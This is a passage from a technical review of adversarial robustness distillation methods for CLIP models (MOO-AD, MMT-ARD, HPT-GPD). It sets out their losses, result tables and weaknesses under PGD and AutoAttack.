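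Suppose the student gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.80 for cat, 0.15 for dog and 0.05 for truck. The untargeted attack pushes the three logits in the proportions −0.20, +0.15 and +0.05, so it pushes three times as hard towards dog as towards truck. Once the probabilities are 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05, that ratio has risen to eleven to one. The attack will nearly always end at dog, wherever it starts. An attack that targets truck pushes the logits in the proportions −0.80, −0.15 and +0.95. This moves the picture towards the boundary between cat and truck, where the teacher's soft labels show how it classifies a cat picture with truck-like patterns.

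Untargeted attacks on ImageNet mostly push images toward the few classes nearest to the correct one. Training on these examples may be enough for a test on ImageNet, where attacks mostly exploit the same nearby classes. A dataset of flowers or cars has different classes, so an attacker can exploit weaknesses that the untargeted examples missed. Targeted examples should cover more of these weaknesses. The results fit this argument. Distillation on targeted examples gave 25.88% on ImageNet, about three points less than with untargeted ones, but 20.59% on the three other datasets, almost four points more.

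Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Distillation via Untargeted and Targeted Intermediate Adversarial Samples*, had already combined untargeted and targeted adversarial examples for conventional classifiers. Their method, DARWIN, might perturb a cat picture away from "cat" and a dog picture towards "cat". The student's prediction on each perturbed picture must stay close to the teacher's prediction on the clean original and away from the teacher's prediction on the other picture. DARWIN also trains on the intermediate steps of each attack. On CIFAR-10 it brought a ResNet-18 to 52.24% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 51.19% for RSLAD and 52.55% for the teacher. Pairing targeted and untargeted examples contributed only about half a point, but these students were trained and tested on the same classes, where targeted examples should help least.

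### Spreading the attacks over many classes

The 2025 method, multi-objective adversarial distillation (MOO-AD), does not choose target classes one by one. It numbers the C classes from 1 to C and gives the attack two quantities to minimise:

F₁(x̂) = Σ_c c · S_c(x̂)

F₂(x̂) = C − F₁(x̂)

F₁ is the average class number under the student's probabilities. The two quantities always add up to C, so lowering one raises the other. This conflict is deliberate because each compromise gives a different average class number, and an even spread of compromises should produce a varied set of wrong answers.

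The examples must also fool the models, so the method subtracts the cross-entropy of both student and teacher with the true label:

F′_j = F_j − γ₁ · CE(S(x̂), y) − γ₂ · CE(T(x̂), y), for j = 1, 2

Both weights γ are 1. To get one particular compromise, the attack uses two preference weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to one, and minimises

max(w₁F′₁, w₂F′₂) + 0.001 · (w₁F′₁ + w₂F′₂)

Without the cross-entropy terms and the small second term, the minimum is where w₁F₁ = w₂F₂, so F₁ = w₂ · C. With ten classes, the weights (0.8, 0.2) lead to an average class number of 2, (0.5, 0.5) to 5 and (0.2, 0.8) to 8, so each pair in effect sets a target for this average. MOO-AD uses ten evenly spread pairs to make ten adversarial examples of every training image, with ten gradient steps each and a budget of 2/255. Another term pushes apart examples with nearly equal objective values.

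The main weakness of this method is that class numbers are arbitrary. A prediction split evenly between classes 1 and 9 has the same F₁ as a confident prediction of class 5. Dong and colleagues consider such mixtures an advantage over targeted attacks, because the mixtures may lie where several decision regions meet. But renumbering the classes would produce different examples, and the researchers don't test how much this matters. On ImageNet, F₁ can reach 1,000, while the cross-entropy terms are usually far smaller. Unless the implementation rescales F₁, which the researchers don't mention, the class numbering may influence the attack more than the goal of fooling the models.

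The paper proves that two examples with clearly different objective values must be at least some minimum distance apart as images, provided F₁ does not change too abruptly. This doesn't show that the examples reach more classes than ordinary targeted attacks would. The method is also hard to reproduce from the paper because the formulas and pseudocode differ on whether the image moves up or down the gradient and whether the student's cross-entropy is added or subtracted. Only moving down the gradient, with both cross-entropies subtracted, fits the stated aim.

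### What the student matches, and the cost of training

For each image x and its ten adversarial versions x̂₁ to x̂₁₀, the student minimises

L = KL(S(x), T(x)) + 4 · average over i of KL(S(x̂_i), T(x̂_i)) + 2.5 · MMD²

The first two terms match the teacher's soft labels on the clean image and on each adversarial version. The last, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the two models' ten adversarial predictions as groups:

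MMD² = average k(T, T′) + average k(S, S′) − 2 · average k(T, S)

Here k measures the similarity of two predictions, and each average is over pairs from the named groups. This term penalises a student whose predictions for all ten versions are alike when the teacher's predictions vary.

MOO-AD gives the teacher the perturbed image, unlike ARD and RSLAD. Goldblum and colleagues had found that this lowered both clean and robust accuracy, but Dong and colleagues argue that targets from the clean image make a student too insensitive to changes in its input. However, the attack also tries to fool the teacher, and when it succeeds, the student learns to copy the teacher's mistake. DAD, which makes its images by attacking CLIP, discards such cases. MOO-AD doesn't filter them out, and it uses the true label only in the attack.

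Training changes only the student's image encoder and takes ten passes over ImageNet. With ten adversarial examples per image, each pass takes 98.9 minutes, for a total of about 16.5 hours on unspecified hardware. One example per image would take 54.8 minutes per pass and 30 would take 181.5, but going from ten to 30 adds only 0.4 points of average robust accuracy. The paper gives no times for competing methods. TeCoA and FARE should need considerably less compute per image, since they make one example instead of ten and need no gradients through a ViT-L/14 teacher.

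Dong and colleagues chose the settings on a tenth of CIFAR-10 and kept them for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 is also one of the 14 zero-shot test sets, so the CIFAR-10 result is not entirely independent of the training choices.

### Clean and robust accuracy

The comparison includes the necessary baseline, a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned with TeCoA and no teacher. It also includes PMG-AFT and FARE, though both take guidance from an ordinary CLIP. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with attacks at 2/255. "Others" is the average over the 14 datasets other than ImageNet, calculated from the individual results, and the AutoAttack column gives the average over all 15.

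| Model | Clean, ImageNet | Clean, others | PGD-20, ImageNet | PGD-20, others | AutoAttack, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA ViT-L/14 (teacher) | 73.61 | 70.77 | 52.15 | 54.34 | not tested |
| Original CLIP ViT-B/32 | 59.13 | 65.31 | 0.54 | 4.08 | not tested |
| ViT-B/32, TeCoA | 54.43 | 48.43 | 27.03 | 27.35 | 25.75 |
| ViT-B/32, PMG-AFT | 51.33 | 49.60 | 26.20 | 28.61 | 26.98 |
| ViT-B/32, FARE | 50.94 | 57.09 | 24.57 | 31.39 | 29.30 |
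| ViT-B/32, MOO-AD | 59.28 | 58.94 | 36.58 | 35.64 | 34.16 |

MOO-AD beats all three baselines in every column. On clean ImageNet pictures, it matches the original CLIP of its size. On the other datasets, it loses about six points of clean accuracy, and on Food101 it falls from 83.84% to 66.01%. In *MMT-ARD*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) try to limit such losses by adding an ordinary CLIP as a second teacher.

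Under PGD, MOO-AD leads FARE by 12.0 points on ImageNet and by an average of 4.3 points on the other datasets. More than a third of that average comes from PCAM, where MOO-AD scores 45.28% under attack and FARE 23.36%. All the models are again close to chance on PCAM even on clean images, so the difference mostly reflects how easily an attack can flip what are essentially guesses. Without PCAM, the average lead shrinks to 2.9 points. The lead also varies by dataset, with 9.1 points on pet breeds and less than one point on cars, aircraft and textures. On EuroSAT's satellite images, TeCoA and PMG-AFT are slightly more robust than MOO-AD.

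The student scores only 1.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so its robustness does not seem to depend on gradient masking. MOO-AD also keeps its advantage at larger budgets, averaging 16.64% under AutoAttack at 4/255, twice the training budget, compared with 11.52% for FARE. When training adjusts only 100 extra input tokens instead of the whole image encoder, MOO-AD reaches 18.75% at 2/255, about two points more than the best baseline.

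Dong and colleagues also say they used adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed around a particular defence, but neither the paper nor its supplement describes any. The omission matters less than it would for a defence that processes images at test time, because the finished student is an ordinary CLIP model that standard gradient attacks can exploit directly. Attacks that use different texts may be a bigger threat. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* reports that TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE models do poorly when attacks aim at parent classes, such as "equine" instead of "horse" or "zebra", and that the resulting images often fool them on the original classes too. MOO-AD builds its training examples from the same basic ImageNet classes, so it may share this weakness.

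### How much of the teacher's robustness the students keep

The teacher's accuracy under PGD-20 averages 54.19% over all 15 datasets. The next table compares the three students with the teacher. "Best baseline" is the best of TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE on the same network.

| Student | TeCoA, no teacher | Best baseline | MOO-AD | MOO-AD as share of teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 27.33 | 30.94 (FARE) | 35.70 | 66% |
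| ResNet-101 | 26.61 | 27.96 (PMG-AFT) | 29.91 | 55% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.20 | 24.68 (PMG-AFT) | 26.33 | 49% |

These shares overstate what distillation achieves, because the same networks reach 50%, 49% and 43% of the teacher's robust accuracy with TeCoA alone. MOO-AD closes 31% of the gap between the TeCoA model and the teacher for ViT-B/32, but only 12% for ResNet-101 and 10% for ResNet-50. It closes 20%, 7% and 6% of the gap between the best baseline and the teacher. The two ResNets are smaller than ViT-B/32 and, unlike it, have a different architecture from the teacher, so it is unclear whether size or architecture limits them.

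The students lose a larger share of the teacher's robust accuracy than of its clean accuracy, of which the three keep 83%, 70% and 67%. The share of robust accuracy they keep also depends strongly on the task. The ViT-B/32 keeps 85% on STL-10, which has ten everyday classes, but only 26% on car models and on aircraft. The overall losses are large compared with those of conventional classifiers. The ResNet-18 that Dong, Koniusz and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 kept 99% of its teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack. But that teacher was only about three and a half points ahead of what a ResNet-18 could reach without a separate teacher, whereas the robust ViT-L/14 is about 27 points ahead of the ViT-B/32 trained with TeCoA.

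All these shares for the CLIP students are calculated from PGD results, because the teacher has no AutoAttack results. The teacher's accuracies are also unusual for a TeCoA model. The ViT-L/14 that Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned with TeCoA at 2/255 had 62.3% robust accuracy on ImageNet, 27.6% on flowers and 22.2% on cars at that budget. The teacher used for MOO-AD has 52.15%, 50.85% and 38.70% on the same datasets. A weaker attack could explain the higher numbers on flowers and cars but not the lower one on ImageNet, so the two models were probably trained differently. Dong and colleagues don't give the budget they used to fine-tune the teacher.

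They also tried only one teacher. In experiments with conventional classifiers, Lee and Chung found that the choice of robust teacher can reduce or worsen robust overfitting. In robust overfitting, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on test images. When teacher and student had the same architecture, the outcome depended on whether the teacher had itself overfitted. Another robust ViT-L/14 could therefore produce noticeably better or worse students.

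### Which parts of the method matter

The ablations show roughly how much of the gain comes from the teacher and how much from the new adversarial examples. The figures are average accuracies over the 15 datasets for ViT-B/32.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, no teacher | 48.83 | 27.33 | 25.75 |
| Distillation, untargeted examples | 55.48 | 32.37 | 31.06 |
| The same with group matching (MMD) | 56.03 | 32.96 | 31.44 |
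| Distillation, multi-objective examples | 57.72 | 34.43 | 33.29 |
| The same with group matching (full MOO-AD) | 58.96 | 35.70 | 34.16 |
| Full MOO-AD with one example per image | 56.97 | 32.17 | 30.89 |

MOO-AD gains 8.4 points over TeCoA under PGD. Distillation with ordinary untargeted examples accounts for 5.0 of those points, switching to multi-objective examples adds 2.1, and matching the predictions as groups adds 1.3. Distillation with untargeted examples alone beats every baseline in average robustness.

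This is hard to reconcile with the finding that motivated the method, which was that untargeted distillation did worse than TeCoA on SUN397, Flower102 and CIFAR-100. If both results describe the same student, the student must trail TeCoA by 2.5 points on these three datasets and beat it by seven or eight on the eleven others besides ImageNet. The two experiments may have used different settings, or the three datasets may be unrepresentative. Either way, the evidence that untargeted distillation fails outside ImageNet is weaker than the paper suggests.

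Part of the remaining gain may come from the number of adversarial examples rather than their variety. With a single multi-objective example per image, the student is no more robust than with untargeted ones. The paper doesn't report how many examples per image the untargeted and targeted versions used. A fair test would also give both versions ten per image, using random starting points for the untargeted attack and ten random target classes for the targeted one.

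Adding untargeted or targeted examples to the multi-objective ones lowered robustness. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 34.16% with multi-objective examples alone, 32.08% with untargeted examples added, 32.83% with targeted ones added and 33.42% with both. Dong and colleagues suspect that the additions disturb the variety of the set, but this doesn't explain why adding both kinds lowered accuracy less than adding one. The weights γ, which set how strongly the examples must fool the models, had little influence. Raising them from 0.5 to 2 increased PGD accuracy on ImageNet by 1.1 points and lowered it on the three other datasets by 0.8.

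The theory gives no reason to prefer multi-objective examples to targeted ones. Dong and colleagues show that the student's error under attack on the training images plus their multi-objective versions is at least as high as on the training images alone, so lowering the first error lowers an upper bound on the second. This requires that the clean error not exceed κ, which measures how much more easily a further attack flips correctly classified adversarial examples than original images. They write that this condition held throughout training, but it failed at the first epoch they list, the sixth, where κ was 0.391 and the clean error was 0.413. It held narrowly in the next four. More importantly, the result is not specific to multi-objective examples, because other sufficiently fragile examples would satisfy the same condition.

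### Retrieval, captions and chest X-rays

Dong and colleagues also applied MOO-AD to BLIP, a model that can match images with texts and write captions. They scored retrieval by how often the correct match ranked first, and captions by CIDEr, which measures similarity to captions written by people. For chest X-rays, they used a CLIP model trained on radiology images and reports. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with a given finding above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. All of these tests used the PGD-20 attack at 1/255.

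| Task | Best baseline, clean | MOO-AD, clean | Best baseline, attacked | MOO-AD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the text for an image (Flickr30k) | 88.2 | 90.8 | 55.9 | 58.2 |
| Finding the image for a text (Flickr30k) | 78.4 | 80.6 | 49.0 | 51.3 |
| Captioning (Nocaps, CIDEr) | 98.1 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 61.5 |
| ChestX-ray14 (AUC) | 0.692 | 0.724 | 0.538 | 0.561 |
| CheXpert (AUC) | 0.857 | 0.883 | 0.688 | 0.715 |
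| PadChest (AUC) | 0.619 | 0.632 | 0.495 | 0.527 |

The improvements are consistent but small. On the medical datasets ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, a perturbation of 1/255 brings even the MOO-AD model's performance close to chance. These results also don't show how much robustness passed from teacher to student, because the paper doesn't name the teachers for these tasks or report their scores.

MOO-AD also did better than the baselines against attacks that change words. Under VLAttack, which alters both image and text, it averaged 28.07%, compared with 23.15% for the best baseline. Under BERT-Attack, which alters only the text, it averaged 40.72%, compared with 37.61%. Distillation left the student's text encoder unchanged, so the better results against BERT-Attack must come from image vectors that still match the right class when the words describing that class change.

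## A robust CLIP and an ordinary CLIP as joint teachers

The MOO-AD student of Dong and colleagues learned only from a robust CLIP and lost clean accuracy outside ImageNet. To limit such losses, Li, Dong and colleagues added an ordinary CLIP ViT-L/14 as a second teacher in MMT-ARD (November 2025). The robust teacher is also a ViT-L/14, and its label, "PMG", suggests that it was fine-tuned with PMG-AFT. The students are again ViT-B/32, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. In the ViT-B/32 experiments, the ordinary teacher could raise clean accuracy by ten points, but only with a large drop in robustness. When the student kept its robustness, its clean accuracy rose by less than two points.

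### Dividing the images between the teachers

MMT-ARD gives each teacher the kind of image it handles well. The ordinary teacher T_ord labels the clean image x, and the robust teacher T_rob labels the perturbed image x′. In outline, the student minimises

L = λ_ord · KL(S(x), T_ord(x)) + λ_rob · KL(S(x′), T_rob(x′))

where the two weights λ set how much each teacher counts. Zhao, Wang and Wei (2023), in *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, had already used nearly the same loss for small conventional classifiers. Their method is called B-MTARD.

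MMT-ARD also varies the weights from image to image with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. When the robust teacher is confident, its target counts for more, and when it is unsure, the student relies more on the ordinary teacher. A simple rule of this kind, for illustration, would be

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 · (c − 0.5)))

where c is the robust teacher's highest class probability and w is its share of the total weight. If c is 0.8, the robust teacher gets 95% of the weight. If c is 0.4, it gets 27%.

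It isn't clear that the weight should move in this direction. Li, Dong and colleagues describe their rule as a way to focus on harder examples, but it shifts weight to the clean image when the robust teacher is unsure, which will often happen on the perturbed images that are hardest to classify. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) instead gives hard adversarial examples more weight when fine-tuning CLIP with a frozen ordinary CLIP as a guide, and it reports higher accuracy under AutoAttack than PMG-AFT. However, Lee and Chung found that confident targets can do harm on images the student cannot learn robustly, which is a reason to trust an unsure teacher less. Li, Dong and colleagues did not test the reverse rule in their weighting experiments.

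### Why the teachers conflict

The ordinary teacher labels clean images and the robust teacher labels perturbed ones, which look almost the same to a person. Suppose the ordinary teacher gives a clean picture of a cat a probability of 0.95 for cat, and the robust teacher gives the perturbed picture 0.55. A student that matches both must lower its probability by 0.40 when each pixel value moves by a step or two, which makes it sensitive to small changes. If the robust teacher labelled both pictures, it might give the clean one 0.65, and the student would only have to learn a 0.10 drop.

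The two teachers also process images differently, starting in the first layers. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary CLIP with versions fine-tuned by FARE and TeCoA. The FARE model's first layer had become a filter that weakens fine detail, where much of the adversarial noise lies. The output of its first attention block barely depended on the image. The block's output for a plain white image had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with its outputs for 500 random images, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP.

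They then replaced the parts of ordinary CLIP one by one with those of the FARE model. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, replacing only the first layer raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the first attention block raised it to 80.7%, close to the maximum. Replacing these early parts lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet. An ordinary teacher's predictions may therefore depend partly on detail that a robust student has to discard.

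Replacing more of the later layers, by contrast, lowered both clean and robust accuracy on Flowers102, which FARE had not used for fine-tuning. This suggests that a robust CLIP loses some accuracy on other datasets because it overfits to ImageNet, which is not necessary for robustness. Nie and colleagues used this finding in a method that keeps all of ordinary CLIP's weights frozen, blurs the input slightly and changes only the first attention block. Averaged over 16 datasets, its clean accuracy was 10.8 points higher than FARE's, and its robust accuracy was 4.4 points higher. Combining the two models by layer may therefore work better than combining their predictions in a loss, though nobody has compared this method with MMT-ARD directly.

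A further source of imbalance is that ordinary classifiers make more confident predictions. Zhao and colleagues measure a teacher's "knowledge scale" as

K = log C − H

where C is the number of classes and H is the entropy of the teacher's prediction, which is zero when the teacher is certain and log C when it considers all classes equally likely. With ten classes, K can't exceed 2.30. On CIFAR-10, their ordinary teacher scored 2.25 and their robust teacher 1.34, so the ordinary teacher's soft labels were almost as sharp as true labels. B-MTARD adjusts the teachers' temperatures during training until the entropies match, which brought the scores to 1.25 and 1.32. It also gives more weight to whichever teacher the student has made less progress in matching.

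### What the weighting experiments found

Li, Dong and colleagues tried several fixed weightings of the two teachers for the ViT-B/32 student. The table orders these by the weight of the robust teacher relative to the ordinary one, and also includes the two teaching methods that don't use fixed weights. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Weights, robust : ordinary | Ratio | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
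| 0.5 : 0.5 | 1 | 72.14 | 11.54 |
| 1 : 0.5 | 2 | 71.26 | 16.18 |
| 3 : 1 | 3 | 69.88 | 18.76 |
| 2 : 0.5 | 4 | 68.72 | 21.84 |
| 3 : 0.5 | 6 | 63.88 | 34.42 |
| 3.5 : 0.5 | 7 | 63.74 | 34.44 |
| 7 : 0.3 | 23 | 62.88 | 34.60 |
| Robust teacher only | no second teacher | 61.96 | 34.56 |
| Confidence weighting | varies by image | 63.48 | 34.78 |

Weighting the two teachers equally raises the student's clean accuracy by 10.2 points compared with using the robust teacher alone, but lowers its accuracy under attack by 23.0 points. Li, Dong and colleagues also tried normalizing the two losses automatically, and robust accuracy fell to 0.34%. Giving the robust teacher six times the weight of the ordinary one restores almost all of the robustness and keeps 1.9 points of the gain in clean accuracy.

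Robust accuracy rises surprisingly abruptly between ratios 4 and 6. The 12.6-point gain is larger than the gain from 1 to 4, and accuracy then hardly changes up to 23. Repeated runs, and a run at ratio 5, would show whether there really is a threshold.

Li, Dong and colleagues conclude that adapting each teacher's weighting to the image works better than static averaging. Adaptive weighting is far better than equal weighting, but a fixed ratio of 3:0.5 does just as well, with 0.4 points more clean accuracy and 0.4 points less robust accuracy. The evidence therefore supports giving the robust teacher most of the weight, but any benefit from adjusting that weight by confidence is too small to see.

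The experiments also leave open how much of the damage comes from conflict between the teachers. In another version, Li, Dong and colleagues averaged the two teachers' output vectors equally and used the result as a single target. That student had 62.22% clean and 34.72% robust accuracy, almost the same as with the robust teacher alone. Giving the ordinary teacher equal weight was therefore very harmful in the loss, where it applied to clean images, but not in the averaged target. This may be because equal losses take too much of the training away from perturbed images. Using the robust teacher to label both clean and perturbed images, with the same equal weights, would test this.

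Zhao and colleagues ran a rough version of that test on CIFAR-10, training two students with RSLAD and two with B-MTARD, with perturbations of up to 8/255. RSLAD uses one robust teacher for both losses, while B-MTARD uses an ordinary teacher for the clean images.

| Student and method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, RSLAD | 83.99 | 53.94 | 50.98 |
| ResNet-18, B-MTARD | 88.20 | 51.68 | 47.44 |
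| MobileNetV2, RSLAD | 83.20 | 53.25 | 50.23 |
| MobileNetV2, B-MTARD | 89.09 | 47.56 | 44.58 |

The second teacher raises clean accuracy by four to six points and lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by about the same amount or somewhat less. The two methods also weight the loss terms differently, so not all of the change is due to the teacher. Still, the drop is far smaller than the 23 points that the CLIP student lost with equal weights.

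*CIARD* (2025) tries to reduce the conflict by adding a loss term that pushes the student's prediction away from the ordinary teacher's when that teacher misclassifies a perturbed image. It also keeps training the robust teacher on the student's latest adversarial examples. With MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, it reached 89.51% accuracy on clean images and 59.10% under attack, compared with 89.09% and 58.79% for B-MTARD. These gains are small, and the attack was FGSM, which takes a single gradient step and is much easier to resist than PGD.

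### The headline gains and the results table

According to the abstract of the MMT-ARD paper, the method improves the ViT-B/32 student's robust accuracy on ImageNet by 4.32 points and its zero-shot accuracy by 3.5 points. In the main results table, however, robust accuracy on ImageNet rises by only 0.34 points, from 49.00% to 49.34%. The weighting experiments are consistent with the table, since confidence weighting gained only 0.22 points over the robust teacher alone. A difference this small could come from random variation between training runs. Li, Dong and colleagues also report the clean gain inconsistently, as 0.38 points in one place and 1.52 in another, and only the second fits their figures.

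ResNet-101 benefits more, with robust accuracy rising by 6.86 points at a budget of 1/255. Li, Dong and colleagues also report that its robust accuracy "more than doubled", with a gain of 2.52 points, or 111.5%. That works out to a rise from about 2.3% to 4.8%, presumably under a stronger attack, so the student still misclassifies about 95% of the images. Similarly, a zero-shot gain of 3.1 points, described as a relative increase of 720%, works out to a rise from about 0.4% to 3.5%. Only the gain at the smallest budget is therefore useful for this network.

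All of these robust accuracies were measured with PGD. The choice of attack matters more here than it did for MOO-AD, which led its baselines by several points and kept its lead under AutoAttack. In the CIFAR-10 comparison between one and two teachers, the ResNet-18 trained with B-MTARD was 2.3 points behind RSLAD under PGD but 3.5 points behind under AutoAttack. A similar shift here would put the ViT-B/32 student behind, since it leads by only 0.34 points.

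*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026), which did use AutoAttack, found a modest benefit on CIFAR-10 from adding an ordinary teacher. In the baseline method, a student learns from a robust teacher's soft labels and internal features. The study replaced the robust teacher's soft labels for clean images with an ordinary teacher's. Clean accuracy rose from 83.25% to 84.08%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed level (51.81% and 51.69%). With different regularization, a similar gain in clean accuracy came with a loss of about 0.4 points of robustness.

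The effect of a second teacher also depended on the student's size. Under CW, another gradient-based attack, a student with 21 million parameters did equally well with one or two teachers. With one million parameters, the single-teacher student reached 46.26%, the two-teacher student 45.79%, and a version that also copied the ordinary teacher's features 44.99%. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that a larger student can better handle information from two very different teachers. If this also holds for CLIP, a second teacher would be least useful for small models, which are the main reason for distillation.

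Li, Dong and colleagues offer heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influence a prediction, as further evidence that the student learns from both teachers. For three ImageNet pictures, they compared the MMT-ARD student's maps with those of a student that had one teacher. The MMT-ARD student's maps were closer to the robust teacher's on all three pictures, but by less than 1%. They were also closer to the ordinary teacher's on two pictures, but slightly further away on the third. Differences this small on only three pictures can't support a general conclusion.

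They also report that training is 2.3 times as efficient as with traditional single-teacher methods. A second teacher adds computation to each training step, so the saving must come from fewer steps or from less computation elsewhere.

### What the margin bound leaves out

The theoretical case for MMT-ARD rests on a margin bound. The margin m(x) is the difference between the student's logit for the correct class and its highest logit for any other class. Bounds of this type use a simple argument. If a perturbation of size ε can reduce the margin by at most K · ε, the student's answer stays correct as long as

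m(x) > K · ε

For example, if the margin is 3 and can shrink by at most 1 for every 1/255 of perturbation, the image is safe at 2/255 but may not be at 4/255. Accurate and confident teachers can help by widening the margin on clean images.

The MMT-ARD bound does not depend on how the teachers behave on perturbed images. Replacing the robust teacher with one that gives the same answers on clean images but fails under every attack would leave the bound unchanged, even though the student would then learn wrong answers for perturbed images. So the bound can't explain why one of the teachers should be robust. Judged on clean images alone, a second ordinary CLIP might look like the better choice.

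An experiment with conventional classifiers shows that a teacher's robustness can matter even when the student is trained to match it only on clean images. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained students to match a teacher's internal features for clean images while also training them for certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verification program can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the correct answer. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy was 64.60% with an adversarially trained teacher, 62.52% with an ordinary teacher, and about 63.5% on average without a teacher. The ordinary teacher therefore lowered certified accuracy by about one point, although the two distilled students had almost the same clean accuracy (81.55% with the adversarially trained teacher and 81.48% with the ordinary one).

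A robust teacher's features for clean images thus seem to contain something useful that clean accuracy does not measure. De Palma also tried giving the robust teacher the perturbed images, as MMT-ARD does, and certified accuracy fell slightly, to 64.15%. The teacher and student had the same small architecture in these experiments, so the effect may differ for a large CLIP teacher and a much smaller student.

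## Ordinary CLIP models as teachers of adversarial robustness

MOO-AD and MMT-ARD both need a robust CLIP teacher, and producing one requires adversarially fine-tuning a large model. Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, argue that an ordinary CLIP can be the teacher instead. They found that adversarial examples made against one CLIP often fail to fool a CLIP with a different architecture, and they call this resistance "proxy adversarial robustness". Their method uses the second CLIP's predictions on such examples to train the first.

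### Why one CLIP resists another's adversarial examples

Fu and colleagues took four ordinary CLIP models (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101), made adversarial examples against each with PGD-10 at 1/255, and had the other three classify them. The models kept most of their accuracy, and the two transformers lost less than the ResNets. Even with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, the other models kept at least 75% of their clean accuracy on examples made against ViT-B/32. ALIGN, Google's counterpart to CLIP, lost even less, and its accuracy on Caltech256 fell only from 81.96% to 80.65% on examples made against a CLIP model.

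This doesn't contradict the finding that ordinary CLIP models have practically no adversarial robustness. PGD follows the gradient of the model under attack, and another model's gradient can point elsewhere. If g is the gradient of model B's loss and h that of model A's, a small perturbation δ raises B's loss by about Σ δ_i · g_i, summed over all pixel values. The best single step against each model then has these effects on B:

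attack on B: ε · Σ |g_i|

attack on A: ε · Σ sign(h_i) · g_i

Suppose the two gradients have the same sign for 55% of the pixel values, and whether the signs agree is unrelated to the size of the gradients. The attack on A then raises B's loss by 0.55 − 0.45 = 10% as much as an attack on B would. Model B may therefore classify the attacked picture correctly even though it is just as fragile as A.

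Robust accuracy counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every perturbation within the budget, while proxy robustness tests just one perturbation, which the attacker chose to fool a different model. Proxy robustness is therefore always at least as high as robust accuracy, and for CLIP it is much higher. Xing and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 0.05% for an ordinary CLIP ViT-B/32 under AutoAttack at 1/255.

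An attacker without access to the target model can also do better than running plain PGD on a different model and transferring the results. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) introduces perturbations designed to work across CLIP models, datasets and tasks. A model with high accuracy on ordinary PGD examples from another CLIP may still be vulnerable to these perturbations.

Conventional classifiers showed no proxy robustness in tests by Fu and colleagues. Adversarial examples made against a ResNet-20 lowered a VGG16's accuracy from 92.97% to 14.57% and a MobileNet's from 88.10% to 7.50%, so different architectures alone don't produce proxy robustness. Fu and colleagues suspect that training image and text encoders together makes CLIP models differ from one another more than ordinary classifiers do, but they don't test this.

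### The losses and the warm-up

In the main phase of training, PGD makes an adversarial example x′ against the student S, and the frozen teacher T labels the same perturbed image:

L_main = KL(S(x′), T(x′))

This can only work as far as the teacher classifies x′ correctly. The student makes a mistake only if it disagrees with the teacher or the teacher is wrong, so

share of S's errors on x′ ≤ share of disagreements with T + share of T's errors on x′

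If the student disagrees with its teacher on 15% of the examples and the teacher is wrong on 20%, the student is wrong on at most 35%. Fu and colleagues derive a similar bound for KL divergence and cross-entropy, but their proof assumes that both obey the triangle inequality, and neither does. The bound on classification errors holds without that assumption.

The bound also shows why it would be useful to know how often the teacher correctly labels adversarial examples made against the student throughout training, since these examples change with every update to the student. Fu and colleagues measured how well ordinary CLIP models resist examples made against other ordinary CLIP models, but not against an increasingly robust student.

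Training with L_main alone damages zero-shot accuracy on clean images, so a gentler warm-up phase comes first. Its loss gives the teacher the clean image:

L_warm = KL(S(x′), T(x))

This is the same arrangement as in ARD, but with an ordinary teacher. The learning rate is low, and after each pass over the data the method updates a running average of the student's weights θ:

θ_avg ← 0.9 · θ_avg + 0.1 · θ

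The average starts at the original CLIP weights, which still have a share of 0.9⁵ = 59% after five passes. The main phase then uses a learning rate a thousand times higher. At the start of each pass, it moves the student halfway back to the warm-up average:

θ ← 0.5 · θ + 0.5 · θ_avg

The high learning rate lets the student change enough to become more robust, and the step back keeps it from changing too much from the original CLIP. Fu and colleagues call the full method heterogeneous proxy transfer with generalization-pivot decoupling (HPT-GPD).

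### Results under PGD and AutoAttack

In the main experiment, a ViT-B/16 taught a ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over Tiny-ImageNet and 15 other datasets, with attacks at 1/255.

| Model | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.88 | 17.38 | 1.74 |
| TeCoA, no teacher | 46.99 | 26.96 | not reported |
| PMG-AFT | 55.18 | 29.95 | 5.58 |
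| HPT-GPD, main loss only | 52.31 | 38.06 | not reported |
| HPT-GPD, full method | 57.75 | 35.16 | 11.43 |

The full method's clean accuracy is only about two points below the original CLIP's, and its accuracy under PGD is 5.2 points above PMG-AFT's. The warm-up lowers accuracy under PGD by 2.9 points and raises clean accuracy by 5.4. Each pass over the data took 1,486 seconds, versus 1,112 for TeCoA and 1,817 for PMG-AFT.

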